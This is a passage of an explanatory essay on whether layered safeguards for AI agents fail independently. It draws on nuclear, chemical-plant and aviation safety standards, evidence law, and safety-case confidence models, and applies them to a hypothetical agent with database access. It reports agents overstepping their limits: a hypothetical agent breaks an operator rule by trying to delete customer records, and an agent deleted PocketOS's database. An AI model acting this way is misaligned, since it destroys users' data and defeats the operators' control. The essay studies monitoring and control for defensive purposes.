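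An empty log is reassuring only if logging is complete. The database staff could compare the records with the previous evening's backup, pick some that have changed, and check that the log contains each change. If they only investigate existing entries, they are testing whether the logged changes happened, and may never discover that the log omits a table.

### Corroboration in Scots law

In Scotland a court generally can't convict someone on the evidence of a single witness, however convincing. The prosecution needs evidence from more than one source that the crime took place and that the accused committed it.

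*Morton v HM Advocate* (1938) held that a victim's statement to someone soon after the crime could not corroborate the victim's later testimony, because both came from the same person. In 2023, Scotland's High Court widened the use of a victim's distress, as seen by someone else, to corroborate the victim's account of a rape. In 2024 it overruled *Morton*, so a victim's statement soon after the crime can now count as corroboration.

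The older rule was right that repeating an account doesn't create a second observer. But a statement made soon after the event can still add evidence, because it makes later invention less likely. It does less to rule out a mistake or a lie at the time. Similarly, a hash-chained log entry makes later fabrication less likely, but does less to show that the entry was accurate when written. Distress is different because another person can observe it and describe it without relying on the victim's account, although that person still has to judge what caused it.

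A company that requires two sources before it closes an incident should define what counts as a source. The agent's transcript and its morning summary are two documents, but both depend on the agent. The transcript can expose a summary that the agent falsified afterwards. But if the agent misunderstood a command when running it, both documents will probably contain the error.

### One defector and about a hundred reports

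In *circular reporting*, information from one source reaches an analyst by several routes and appears to come from several sources. A related failure occurred in the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had these laboratories and described four human sources for the claim.

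A presidential commission on the intelligence failure reported in 2005 that nearly all the information came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence interviewed him and shared the results with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated about a hundred reports. The CIA did not get to question him until 2004. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another of the four sources a fabricator, but his information stayed in use.

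The number of reports from Curveball was no measure of how likely his story was to be true. If a fabricator would tell a consistent story anyway, the hundredth consistent report adds almost nothing to the first. Satellite images also contradicted his account by showing a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly used at one site, but analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. By contrast, AS 1105 requires auditors to do whatever further work is needed to resolve a conflict between sources.

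Curveball's hundred reports all came from one informant, and the database company could similarly end up with several reports that rest on one log entry. Suppose the log wrongly contains "0 customer rows changed". The judge model cites the entry, a dashboard displays it in green, and a weekly report counts the night as safe. A manager who sees all three has only one observation, and correcting the log won't correct the weekly report unless somebody traces where the figure was used.

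### Questions to ask of a log

These cases suggest some questions that the staff could ask before they count the log as a second source.

| Question | What the staff could do |
|---|---|
| Where did the information originate? | Trace the judge's report, the dashboard and the weekly summary back to the entries they use, and count a shared entry once |
| Did it pass through anyone whose work it is supposed to check? | Fetch the log with an account that neither the agent nor the administrator of the credential controls |
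| Would the log contain an entry if a record had changed? | Start from known changes, including some by unusual routes, and look for each one |
| Was the entry true when the software wrote it? | Compare a sample of entries with the stored data |
| Could anyone have changed it since? | Check the hash chain against a copy held elsewhere |
| What happens if the log contradicts the gate? | Decide in advance that an unexplained write suspends the agent until someone has accounted for it |

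The company should start by checking whether the log recorded the changes it already knows about. If the log omits half of all writes to customer records, an empty log can't have a likelihood ratio above 2 as evidence that a particular write didn't happen, even if nobody can tamper with the log and an outside expert reads it every morning.

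## What standards require before two protections count as two

Auditors have to decide whether two documents are separate pieces of evidence. Engineers who design reactors, chemical plants and aircraft have to make a similar decision about protections, because a second one doesn't automatically count as separate from the first. Their standards contain tests that the database company can apply to its own safeguards.

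### Reactors and the single-failure criterion

In the United States, the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* set minimum design requirements for water-cooled reactors. One of the basic ideas is the *single-failure criterion*, which requires a system to still be able to perform its safety functions after any one of its components has failed. Lecture slides from MIT's Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering describe the aim as high reliability without having to quantify it. The engineer looks for the worst single failure and checks what the system can still do.

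The database company's original three safeguards fail this test. If the credential fails, nothing else stops a deletion. The agent has already broken the operator rule by then, and the judge model and the log only report what happened.

Two copies of the same faulty program could pass the test, since either can take over if the other's hardware breaks. The design criteria therefore also require separation and diversity. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) quotes the relevant criteria. Criterion 22 requires designers to use different functions, components or principles of operation "to the extent practical". Criterion 24 limits the connections between protection systems and the systems that run the plant. Criterion 26 requires "two independent reactivity control systems of different design principles", one of which must use control rods.

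In the database example, the agent does the routine work and the credential protects against the agent. If the agent's account could edit its own permissions, the two would be connected in the way Criterion 24 is meant to limit.

### Software that fails in every copy

The Branch Technical Position is guidance for NRC staff who review digital safety systems. It isn't binding, but applicants have to identify and justify any departures from it in their designs. It lists three features that can make redundant systems vulnerable to a common-cause failure: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and dependencies that nobody has identified.

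According to the NRC, traditional design analysis can't predict how likely shared failures are. Applicants therefore assume that such a failure happens. They must then show that the design would prevent it or limit its effects, or that it isn't significant for the plant's overall risk.

A reviewer can drop a shared software failure from further consideration if the system is diverse enough. The NRC sets five conditions for this.

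1. Each part can perform the safety function by itself.
2. The parts don't rely on common components and aren't vulnerable to the same common-cause failures.
3. They don't share resources, such as power supplies or memory, or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all.
4. Each part is reliable in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
5. Staff check periodically that each part still works.

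Suppose the company moves its judge in front of the database, where it can block a command before it runs. The judge and the credential could then each stop a deletion, as the first condition requires. But if one administrator account can edit both the permissions and the judge's instructions, the pair would probably fail the third condition.

Testing can also satisfy the reviewer, but the test has to cover every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. Only very simple systems can meet this standard. If the database has 40 tables and three kinds of write, the company can try all 120 combinations with the agent's credential in a few minutes. It should also test indirect routes, such as stored procedures (small programs inside the database), which can also be listed in full. A judge model that reads 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{470}$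 possible inputs, which is too many to test.

The NRC doesn't offer a reliable way to score diversity. It mentions one published method, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants shouldn't rely on it alone.

NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition of an engineering standard that, unlike the 1991 edition, has a clause on common-cause failure. The clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function, would be legally binding, while the methods in the rest of the clause would be guidance.

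A larger proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen the older criteria by letting applicants deviate from the general design criteria without an exemption. The NRC (2026) announced it on 1 July. It was not yet final in late October, when a narrower rule on using test data from government reactor projects became the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

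### Protection layers in chemical plants

Chemical plants and refineries use *layer-of-protection analysis*. The analyst picks one accident with one cause, estimates how often the cause arises, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection fails when needed. The analyst may count a protection only if it qualifies as an *independent protection layer*. Guidance in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, describes four properties such a layer needs.

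- *Specificity*: the layer is designed to prevent or limit the consequences of this particular accident.
- *Independence*: it doesn't depend on the other layers, and whatever caused the accident can't disable it.
- *Dependability*: it works when needed, and cuts the risk at least tenfold.
- *Auditability*: staff can test it regularly and confirm that it still works.

The table applies these tests to one accident, in which the agent mistakes old customer records for duplicates and tries to delete them. It also includes two improvements the company could make.

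| Protection | Can it prevent the loss? | Is it independent? | Does it cut the risk tenfold? | Separate credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credential | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't change its permissions | Yes, if it misses no more than 1 attempt in 10 | Yes |
| Operator rule, with the judge reading the transcript afterwards | Only if the agent obeys | No, because the agent's own mistake causes the accident | No | None |
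| Audit log | No | Depends on who writes it | No | None |
| Judge model that rules on each command first | Yes | Only if it doesn't share the agent's mistake | Not at most of the miss rates measured so far | Usually none |
| Log with an alert, a person on call and a backup | It can prevent permanent loss | Only if the agent can't reach the alert or the backup | Only if the whole chain works 9 times in 10 | Possible |

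Only the credential earns credit in the company's setup. If the agent attempts a deletion on 1 night in 100, it makes about 3.65 attempts a year. Counting all three safeguards, each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing, gives one successful deletion about every 270 years, while counting only the credential gives one about every 2.7 years.

Moving the judge in front of the database lets it prevent harm, but it may still miss too many harmful actions. Anthropic's judge missed 17 per cent of the real actions that overstepped what users wanted, a sixfold reduction in risk. In Yang's tests, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent of harmful actions when reviews counted as catches, just short of a tenfold reduction. The OpenAI judge missed only 1.4 per cent on the same basis, but the company could rely on that figure only if somebody were available to decide the reviews.

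Two weak judges don't always combine into even one layer. Haiku and Opus would, because together they missed only 5.2 per cent of harmful actions, a nineteenfold reduction. But that is far short of the hundredfold reduction expected of two layers.

### When a log earns credit

A log can become part of a protection if someone acts on it in time. The NRC sets conditions for relying on a human operator. Tests must show that the operator's action is feasible and reliable in the time available. The operator's equipment must be accessible during the event and unlikely to fail for the same reason as the automatic system. Manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, so that the operator's command doesn't pass through it.

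The agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, too fast for a person reading an alert to stop it. A person could have restored the records if a backup had been out of the agent's reach. Customers would still have experienced the outage, so the company should define the accident as permanent loss of records if it wants to count restoration as a protection.

The chain can easily fall short of the required reliability. Suppose the log records 95 per cent of deletions, the alert works 98 per cent of the time, the person on call responds in time on 90 per cent of occasions, and the backup restores correctly 95 per cent of the time. If these failures are independent, the whole chain works with probability

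$$0.95\times0.98\times0.90\times0.95\approx0.80.$$

It fails 1 time in 5, so it doesn't qualify as a layer, even though every step works at least 9 times in 10.

The NRC warns that operators may take longer to correct an emergency system that starts only partly but reports success than one that doesn't start at all. Similarly, if a restore recovers only half the records but the dashboard shows it as complete, staff may stop looking for the rest.

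The company has to repeat this analysis for each kind of accident. The read-only credential does not count as protection against copying of the customer table or against a deletion through the infrastructure provider. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which proposes a method for turning written policies into controls on AI agents, calls a badly placed rule a design failure even if the software executes it correctly.

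### Scoring the shared fraction

Even protections that pass these tests may share some failures. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a scoring method for estimating the beta factor, the fraction of a channel's failures that the other channels share. Engineers answer questions about the design, which earns more points if the channels are physically separate or use different technologies, or if different people maintain them at different times. A lookup table converts the total into a beta factor. For a pair of channels, it ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic units, and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the devices that carry out the safety action.

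The method is meant for hardware failures, and judge models can fall far outside its range. Fitting the beta-factor formula to Yang's counts for Haiku and Opus gives a shared fraction of about 46 per cent, more than four times the highest value in the scoring table. For Opus and the fixed rules, the estimate is about zero. A company that copied a value such as 5 per cent from the table would greatly underestimate the shared fraction for the two judges and perhaps overestimate it for Opus and the rules.

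Ashmore and colleagues quote the standard's warning that no algorithm for combining protective techniques will be right for every application, because so many factors affect software. The standard still requires engineers to look for common causes and defend against the credible ones.

### Common-mode analysis in aviation

Aircraft designers look for shared failures with a *common-mode analysis*, one of the methods in ARP4761A, the 2023 edition of the industry's safety assessment guideline. The analyst starts with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. Wherever the tree requires two failures to happen together, the analyst checks whether a single cause could produce both. Possible causes include a shared requirement, manufacturing fault, maintenance error or environment.

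For the database, the accident might be "the agent deletes records and nobody finds out". In the fault tree, this happens only if the credential, the judge and the log all fail. The company may multiply their miss rates only after it has looked for causes that could make them fail together, such as the shared administrator account.

Finding a common cause is easier than proving that none remains. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the 1996 edition of the guideline gives techniques for finding parts that might fail together but doesn't describe how to protect software against such failures. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, notes that engineers usually can't measure how different two programs are. It therefore treats the difference as extra protection on top of normal development work.

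Airbus followed the same principle on the A320. The aircraft's flight controls used two types of computer, with different processors and four different programs between them. Airbus developed each program to the most demanding software standard of the time, without relying on the others to compensate for its faults. By December 1992, after 1.5 million flight hours, an aircraft had lost both computers of one type only once, when the air conditioning failed and a batch of components couldn't tolerate the heat. The other type took over. This is a good example of diversity working, but one success is little evidence about software faults.

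When Boeing was developing the 7J7 aircraft, its separate programming teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. For the later 777, Boeing relied mostly on different processors and compilers (programs that translate code for a processor). Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the two aircraft that designers can't rely on diverse software to prevent common-mode failures.

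The company therefore shouldn't accept a weaker judge model on the grounds that the credential will catch what the judge misses. It should make each safeguard as good as it reasonably can and treat any benefit from diversity as a bonus.

### What AI laws and codes ask for

AI rules cover some of the same topics, but with much less detail about independence. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists measures they might use, such as filtering inputs and outputs, changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. These measures should also withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. But the chapter doesn't set a minimum number of layers or a test for whether two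 of them fail independently.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, decides whether its measures are adequate, and uses outside assessors. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so whether failing to check safeguards for shared weaknesses breaks the law depends largely on what the developer promised.

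Both the code and SB 53 focus more on independent assessors than on independent safeguards. An outside assessor can help find failures that safeguards share, but only if checking for them is part of the assessment.

Company frameworks have called for layered protections and tests of how well they work. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required defence in depth against misuse of its more dangerous models, as well as red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the protections. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's 2024 frameworks, which both companies have since revised. Google DeepMind's had several levels of protection. One level called for the industry's full range of safeguards with periodic red-teaming, and the next called for a safety case that incidents would stay below a set number. OpenAI's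 combined training with guardrails.

McDermid and colleagues found the target for incidents odd, since any number above zero seems too many when the harm is catastrophic. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, because several others would still have to fail before anyone was harmed. That interpretation is reasonable only if the safeguards don't share a weakness, so it needs a test of independence. The frameworks, as McDermid and colleagues describe them, don't include one.

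ISO/IEC TR 5469, a non-binding international technical report from 2024, discusses how AI can be used in safety functions. It describes architectures in which a conventional system supervises an AI component, and the use of redundancy and diversity. NIST, the US standards agency, also has a non-binding programme for assessing AI risks. McDermid and colleagues describe it as using model tests, red-teaming and field trials.

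| Rule or framework | Several layers | Evidence of independence | Tests of the safeguards | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Lists measures but sets no minimum | No specific test | Yes, including against attempts to get round them | The Act is, the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developer decides | No specific test | Developer must describe its assessments | Yes |
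| Anthropic's policy, 2025 version | Yes | No specific test | Yes, by red-teaming | Voluntary when written |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024 version | Yes | No specific test | Yes, by red-teaming | Voluntary when written |
| OpenAI's framework, 2024 version | Yes | No specific test | Yes, by red-teaming and evaluations | Voluntary when written |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes them as an option | Discusses diversity | Discusses verification | No |

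Red-teaming the assembled system can reveal an attack that gets past every layer, whatever the reason. If the testers find none, though, the developer still doesn't know whether one strong safeguard stopped every attack. Testing each layer separately on the same attacks would show whether one did.

The layers can be less separate than they look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a description of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for protecting language models. The software can check the user's input, the documents the system retrieves, the use of tools and the final output. If a company used the same safety model for all four checks, a harmful request that the model failed to recognize could pass every one.

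### Should AI developers adopt the older standards?

McDermid and colleagues argue that AI developers could learn from established safety engineering, especially its attention to common-mode failures. Two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and two safeguards adapted from one underlying model could inherit the same weakness. They are particularly doubtful about safety arguments that rely on one AI system's assessment of another, unless the assessing system is a different model trained on different data.

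Current practice also relies heavily on testing. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) says that AI companies have converged on layered guardrails, but that these "rarely guarantee safety". It recommends adapting methods from robotics, where a supervising controller enforces fixed limits on what a machine can do.

The main objection is that the older methods need data that AI developers lack. A pump manufacturer may have decades of failure records, while a judge model may be a few months old. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets can be as low as one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas attacks on AI models in published tests have had success rates in the tens of per cent. Analysts also know mostly broad types of failure in general-purpose models, such as behaving badly in unfamiliar conditions, and can't inspect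 the models well enough to trace the causes.

This objection is strong against claims of very low failure rates but weaker against the protection-layer test. A company needs only about 30 planted attempts without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 10. The NRC's approach to software doesn't require a failure rate, because the applicant assumes that the shared failure happens and examines what would still work.

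Models also change more often than industrial equipment, and Sonnet's error rates changed greatly when Yang switched to a fixed version. The NRC accepts test results only if the installed system will perform the same functions as the tested one. For a judge model, that means fixing the version and repeating the tests whenever it changes. It is practical to repeat thirty planted attempts each time, but not a full analysis by hand. McDermid and colleagues think software will have to do much of this work.

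Opponents who adapt are a harder problem because layer-of-protection analysis treats a miss rate as a stable property of the equipment, but an attacker can search for the attempts that a judge misses. The NRC's guidance on common-cause failure doesn't solve this, since it deals with hidden design defects. Reviewers using that guidance check only that security features don't make the safety system worse.

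The company could therefore adopt the questions about structure more confidently than the numbers. If one account controls two safeguards, they are vulnerable to both accidents and attacks. But a miss rate of 1 in 10 on planted mistakes may be almost useless for predicting how often a safeguard would miss an attacker who can rehearse.

### Certifying the simple safeguard

The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) examines whether the usual idea of a guardrail is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control AI risks. One way to avoid some of the difficulties above is to certify a simple safeguard, like the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, instead of the complex model it protects. Engineers then have to show that the safeguard will keep the result within safe limits whatever the model does, without having to predict everything it might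 do.

The read-only credential is a good candidate. The company can test every kind of write, keep the permissions unchanged when it upgrades the agent, and rely on the credential even if the agent is hostile. The company still has to show that the agent has no other route to the records, such as the one through the infrastructure provider at PocketOS.

This approach works less well when harm depends on the purpose of a command, which a simple rule can't detect. The company could still limit the damage by capping the number of customer records the agent can read each night. With 100,000 customers and a cap of 200 records, copying the whole table would take at least 500 nights. The cap wouldn't identify a theft, and it would interfere with maintenance jobs that need to read the whole table.

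## How a corroborated event enters a safety case

If the company certifies its read-only credential, it has to justify the certificate. Engineers usually do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A night on which every safeguard held can be evidence in a safety case, but how much it adds depends on the assumptions already in the rest of the argument.

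### Two channels and two lines of argument

A *channel* is a protection that can stop an accident by itself, and a *leg* is a separate line of argument for a safety claim. Suppose the company has put its judge model in front of the database. The judge and the credential are then two channels, and a deletion goes through only if both fail. The claim that the credential works might have two legs: staff attempted many forbidden writes and the database refused them all, and a reviewer checked the permissions line by line and found nothing wrong.

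Both legs concern the same channel. The agent can delete records if the channel fails, whereas a failed leg leaves the staff with a belief they have no good reason to hold, whether or not the credential works.

Legs can share assumptions even when different people do the work. The staff who planted the writes and the reviewer who read the permissions both needed to know which tables contain customer records. If they both used a policy text that omits the loyalty points table, both legs succeed while that table stays writable. Any doubt about the policy text therefore applies to both legs.

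### The doubt that two legs leave

The safety case for the Sizewell B protection software used a two-legged argument, and a British defence standard suggested pairing a proof of correctness with statistical testing. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) asked how much confidence the second leg adds.

They separate two sources of doubt in a leg. The evidence may be too thin, so that the claim could be false even if the leg's assumptions are true. Call the chance of this $\alpha$. The assumptions may also be false, with probability $p$. If we assume pessimistically that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are, the doubt left by one leg is at most

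$$\alpha(1-p)+p.$$

With $\alpha$ and $p$ both at 10 per cent, the doubt is 19 per cent. More testing reduces $\alpha$ but not $p$, so testing alone cannot bring the doubt below 10 per cent.

With a second leg of the same quality, the result depends on $r$, the chance that both legs' assumptions are false, and on how much two sound legs add to each other. Bloomfield and Littlewood mostly assume that they add nothing, but also consider the optimistic view that two sound legs make the claim certain. The table shows the result under both views for different values of $r$.

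| Relation between the two legs' assumptions | Chance both are false | Doubt if two sound legs add nothing | Doubt if two sound legs settle the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always false together | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Partly linked | 5% | 14.5% | 6% |
| Independent | 1% | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Never false together | 0% | 10% | 2% |

Multiplying the two legs' doubts would give 19 per cent of 19 per cent, or 3.6 per cent, which is reasonable if the assumptions are independent. If they are partly linked, this figure is too low even on the optimistic view, because the chance that both legs rest on false assumptions is already 5 per cent.

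Assumptions are often linked through the people who make them. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that engineers who discovered that their tests didn't represent real use might reasonably wonder whether they had understood the system well enough to specify it. They also cite a study of measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that physicists overstated the accuracy of their results for more than a century, even though colleagues and rivals kept checking them.

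Two legs of different kinds can do better. Suppose one leg is the testing leg above and the other is a proof whose only doubt is a 10 per cent chance that its specification is wrong. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, the remaining doubt is 1.9 per cent, the product of the two legs' doubts. If there is a 5 per cent chance that both legs' assumptions are false, the remaining doubt rises to 5.5 per cent. The legs can also conflict, since a single failure in testing would refute a proof that the software never fails.

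### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a second favourable argument can reduce confidence in a safety claim. This differs from adding a second channel that can stop an accident, which never makes the pair worse at stopping it than the first channel alone.

Their model concerns software that has to respond to demands, and the claim is that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000. It has six variables:

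- the software's true failure rate
- whether the specification is correct
- whether engineers succeed in verifying the software against the specification
- whether the *oracle*, the means of deciding if a test result is right, is correct
- whether any test reveals a failure
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

The specification links the two legs because engineers verify the software against it and derive the oracle from it. Littlewood and Wright assume pessimistically that any software passes verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reveals a failure.

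With one plausible set of beliefs and 4,602 tests without a failure, verification alone and testing alone each leave a doubt of 12 per cent, and together they leave 4.5 per cent. Adding the second leg removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, but the remaining doubt is about three times the 1.4 per cent that multiplying the two doubts would give.

The link between the specification and the oracle can matter far more than this. In another example, the specification has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the two legs leave a doubt of 0.02 per cent. If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, they leave 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as much.

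The table shows an example in which verification lowers confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Chance that the specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.03% |
| Verification succeeds | 96.6% | 3.9% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| Both | 96.7% | 3.7% |

The test results and the successful verification each raise an assessor's confidence when considered alone. But an assessor who already has the test results should become less confident on learning that verification succeeded.

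This is because successful verification is unlikely if the specification is correct. The assessor in this example thinks that only about 1 per cent of software built to a correct specification is perfect, and that imperfect software almost never passes verification. If the specification is wrong, all software passes. After the tests, successful verification is about 90 times as probable with a wrong specification as with a correct one. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, so the 10,006 tests could not have revealed a failure.

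This reversal can occur only if a favourable result is more likely when some assumption is false. The system must also be more likely to be unsafe when that assumption is false, and the other leg must depend on it, either directly or through a linked assumption.

Littlewood and Wright found their example by a numerical search, and they acknowledge that some of its figures look unrealistic, such as the initial near certainty that the specification is correct. They don't say whether real experts' beliefs would behave this way. They found no example in which successful tests lowered confidence that verification had already raised.

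A similar reversal could easily happen at the database. Suppose a script compares the agent's permissions with a reference file that lists the customer tables. When the file is intact, the script reports a trivial mismatch, such as a renamed column, 9 times in 10, but when the file is empty, the check always passes. The staff also used the file to choose their planted writes, so if it were empty, they would have tested nothing.

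After the planted writes, the staff think there is a 2 per cent chance that the file is empty. If it is, there is an even chance that the agent can write to a customer table, and if it isn't, they are sure that the agent can't. They therefore put the overall chance that the agent can write to a customer table at 1 per cent. When the script then passes without comment, the chance of an empty file rises to 17 per cent, which raises the overall chance to about 8.5 per cent. The staff should open the file before they add the pass to the safety case.

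### A judge model and a gate that may have no faults

A simple gate makes part of the argument easier because Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a complicated channel and a possibly perfect one applies to it. Their proof is short enough to apply directly to the judge and the credential.

When the agent attempts a forbidden write, the judge either catches it or misses it, and the credential either has a fault or has none. The write succeeds only if the judge misses it and the credential is faulty. Even a faulty credential might stop this particular write, but the proof assumes that it doesn't. Therefore

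$$P(\text{write succeeds})\le P(\text{judge misses}\mid\text{credential faulty})\times P(\text{credential faulty}).$$

If a fault in the credential does not change how often the judge misses, the first factor is the judge's miss rate. With the earlier figures (a miss rate of 1 in 10 and a 99 per cent chance that the credential has no faults), the bound is again 1 in 1,000.

The 99 per cent has to be the probability that the credential would stop every forbidden write the claim covers. Littlewood and Rushby call this "perfection" rather than "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against written requirements, which may be wrong. A proof that the permissions match the policy text is good evidence of perfection, but doesn't establish it if the text omits a table.

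The bound must also use the judge's miss rate when the credential is faulty. If the judge receives the database's error messages before it rules on the agent's next command, it may catch repeated attempts more often when the credential works. If it misses 1 attempt in 10 with a working credential but 3 in 10 with a faulty one, the bound is 3 in 1,000.

A misconfiguration breaks the result more directly. If an administrator has given the agent write access, the chance of a fault is 100 per cent, and the only protection left is the judge, with its miss rate of 1 in 10. Even without a known misconfiguration, the 99 per cent figure goes out of date as people change the permissions. With a 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed mistake each week, the chance of a fault reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. The company should repeat the permissions check after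 every change instead of relying on the original certificate.

Staff may also be unsure of the two probabilities, and the same worry may affect both. Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo later found a result that deals with this, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the staff are 95 per cent confident that the judge's miss rate is below 1 in 10 and 90 per cent confident that the chance of a fault in the credential is below 1 in 100. They can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the product is below 1 in 1,000, however their doubts are related.

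A separate monitor's alarm must also be able to trigger a response. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the output of whichever appeared healthier, but that computer could no longer send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both computers had failed.

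Littlewood and Rushby trace this to a shared mistake in the requirements for assessing a computer's health. The company would make a similar mistake if its software ignored the judge's alarms whenever the permissions script reported "clear".

### Putting numbers on AI safety cases

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in a safety case arguing that an advanced AI model lacked the ability to enable serious cyberattacks. They examined one small part of the case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

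That claim holds only if monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five, and the developer takes the model offline within one more. The argument has seven components, counting the assumptions behind each step. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim, each component needs a confidence of about 99.3 per cent. With lower, illustrative confidences, multiplying them gave about 20 per cent confidence in the claim, and a more cautious method that adds the doubts gave zero.

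Barrett and colleagues took both methods from Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and challenging safety cases. Its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, no longer recommend either method for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025), because both give very low figures for large arguments, whatever their structure. They now choose the formula according to how an argument's parts support the claim. The table uses their example of three parts with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

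| How the three parts support the claim | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| All three must be true, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but their support overlaps completely | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

In the seven-day example, all three steps must succeed, and each depends on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it is right to multiply the figures for the steps, provided that each figure already assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The product is 21.8 per cent, before allowing for any further doubt about how the steps fit together.

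Independence is also a claim that needs support. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.5 per cent. They then multiply the 99.5 per cent by their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90 per cent, overall confidence is 89.5 per cent.

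This is less than the 95 per cent from testing alone, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the methods overlap but testing still supports the claim. If complete overlap left the confidence at 95 per cent, the weighted average would be about 99 per cent. That average would be too high if the overlap came from a false assumption behind both methods. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, the type of model that Littlewood and Wright used, when the dependencies are complicated. Their simpler formula for diverse legs can't represent a favourable leg that lowers confidence, because each leg in the formula can only remove doubt.

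They also apply numbers only after checking that the argument is logically sound and answering the known objections. Many practitioners would probably distrust the numbers even then. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

Finding a source for the starting probabilities is also difficult. Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. They made estimates, received a summary of the panel's answers, and revised their estimates for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

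When the panel assessed objections to the cyberattack safety case, it gave a 67 per cent probability to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The standard deviation over ten runs was only 6 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but fifty copies of one model can share an error, as the studies of repeated sampling found. The method also gives more weight to simulated experts whose estimates change little between rounds, so a consistent mistake would count for more.

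### The database event as an entry

Barrett and colleagues distinguish arguments that an AI system is unable to cause harm, arguments that safeguards would stop it (*control*), and arguments that it wouldn't try (*trustworthiness*). Suppose the company's safety case includes a trustworthiness argument that the agent obeys the rule against changing customer records, and a control argument that the safeguards would stop it if it didn't.

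The blocked deletion refutes the trustworthiness leg as written, because the agent broke the rule. It also gives the control leg one success, which is weak evidence about the credential's miss rate. The company can replace the trustworthiness leg with the claim that the agent rarely attempts a forbidden change, but it would need records from many nights to support that.

The event can also support a narrower claim about the night itself. The table shows a possible entry for the original arrangement, in which the judge reads the transcript afterwards. Its test results and odds are invented.

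| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent changed no customer record during last night's run |
| Event | The agent mistook old records for duplicates and tried to delete them. The database refused, the judge flagged the attempt, and the log recorded the refusal. Neither the judge nor the log search found a completed write |
| Safeguards that faced a demand | The credential, for one type of write to one table. The operator rule, which failed. The judge and the log, but only for a refused command |
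| What the safeguards share | The policy text that lists customer tables, the administrator account, and the program that prepares commands for the judge and the log search |
| Evidence about joint misses | Staff planted 300 completed writes in a test copy, and the judge and the log search never both missed the same one |
| Likelihood ratio | No more than 100 |
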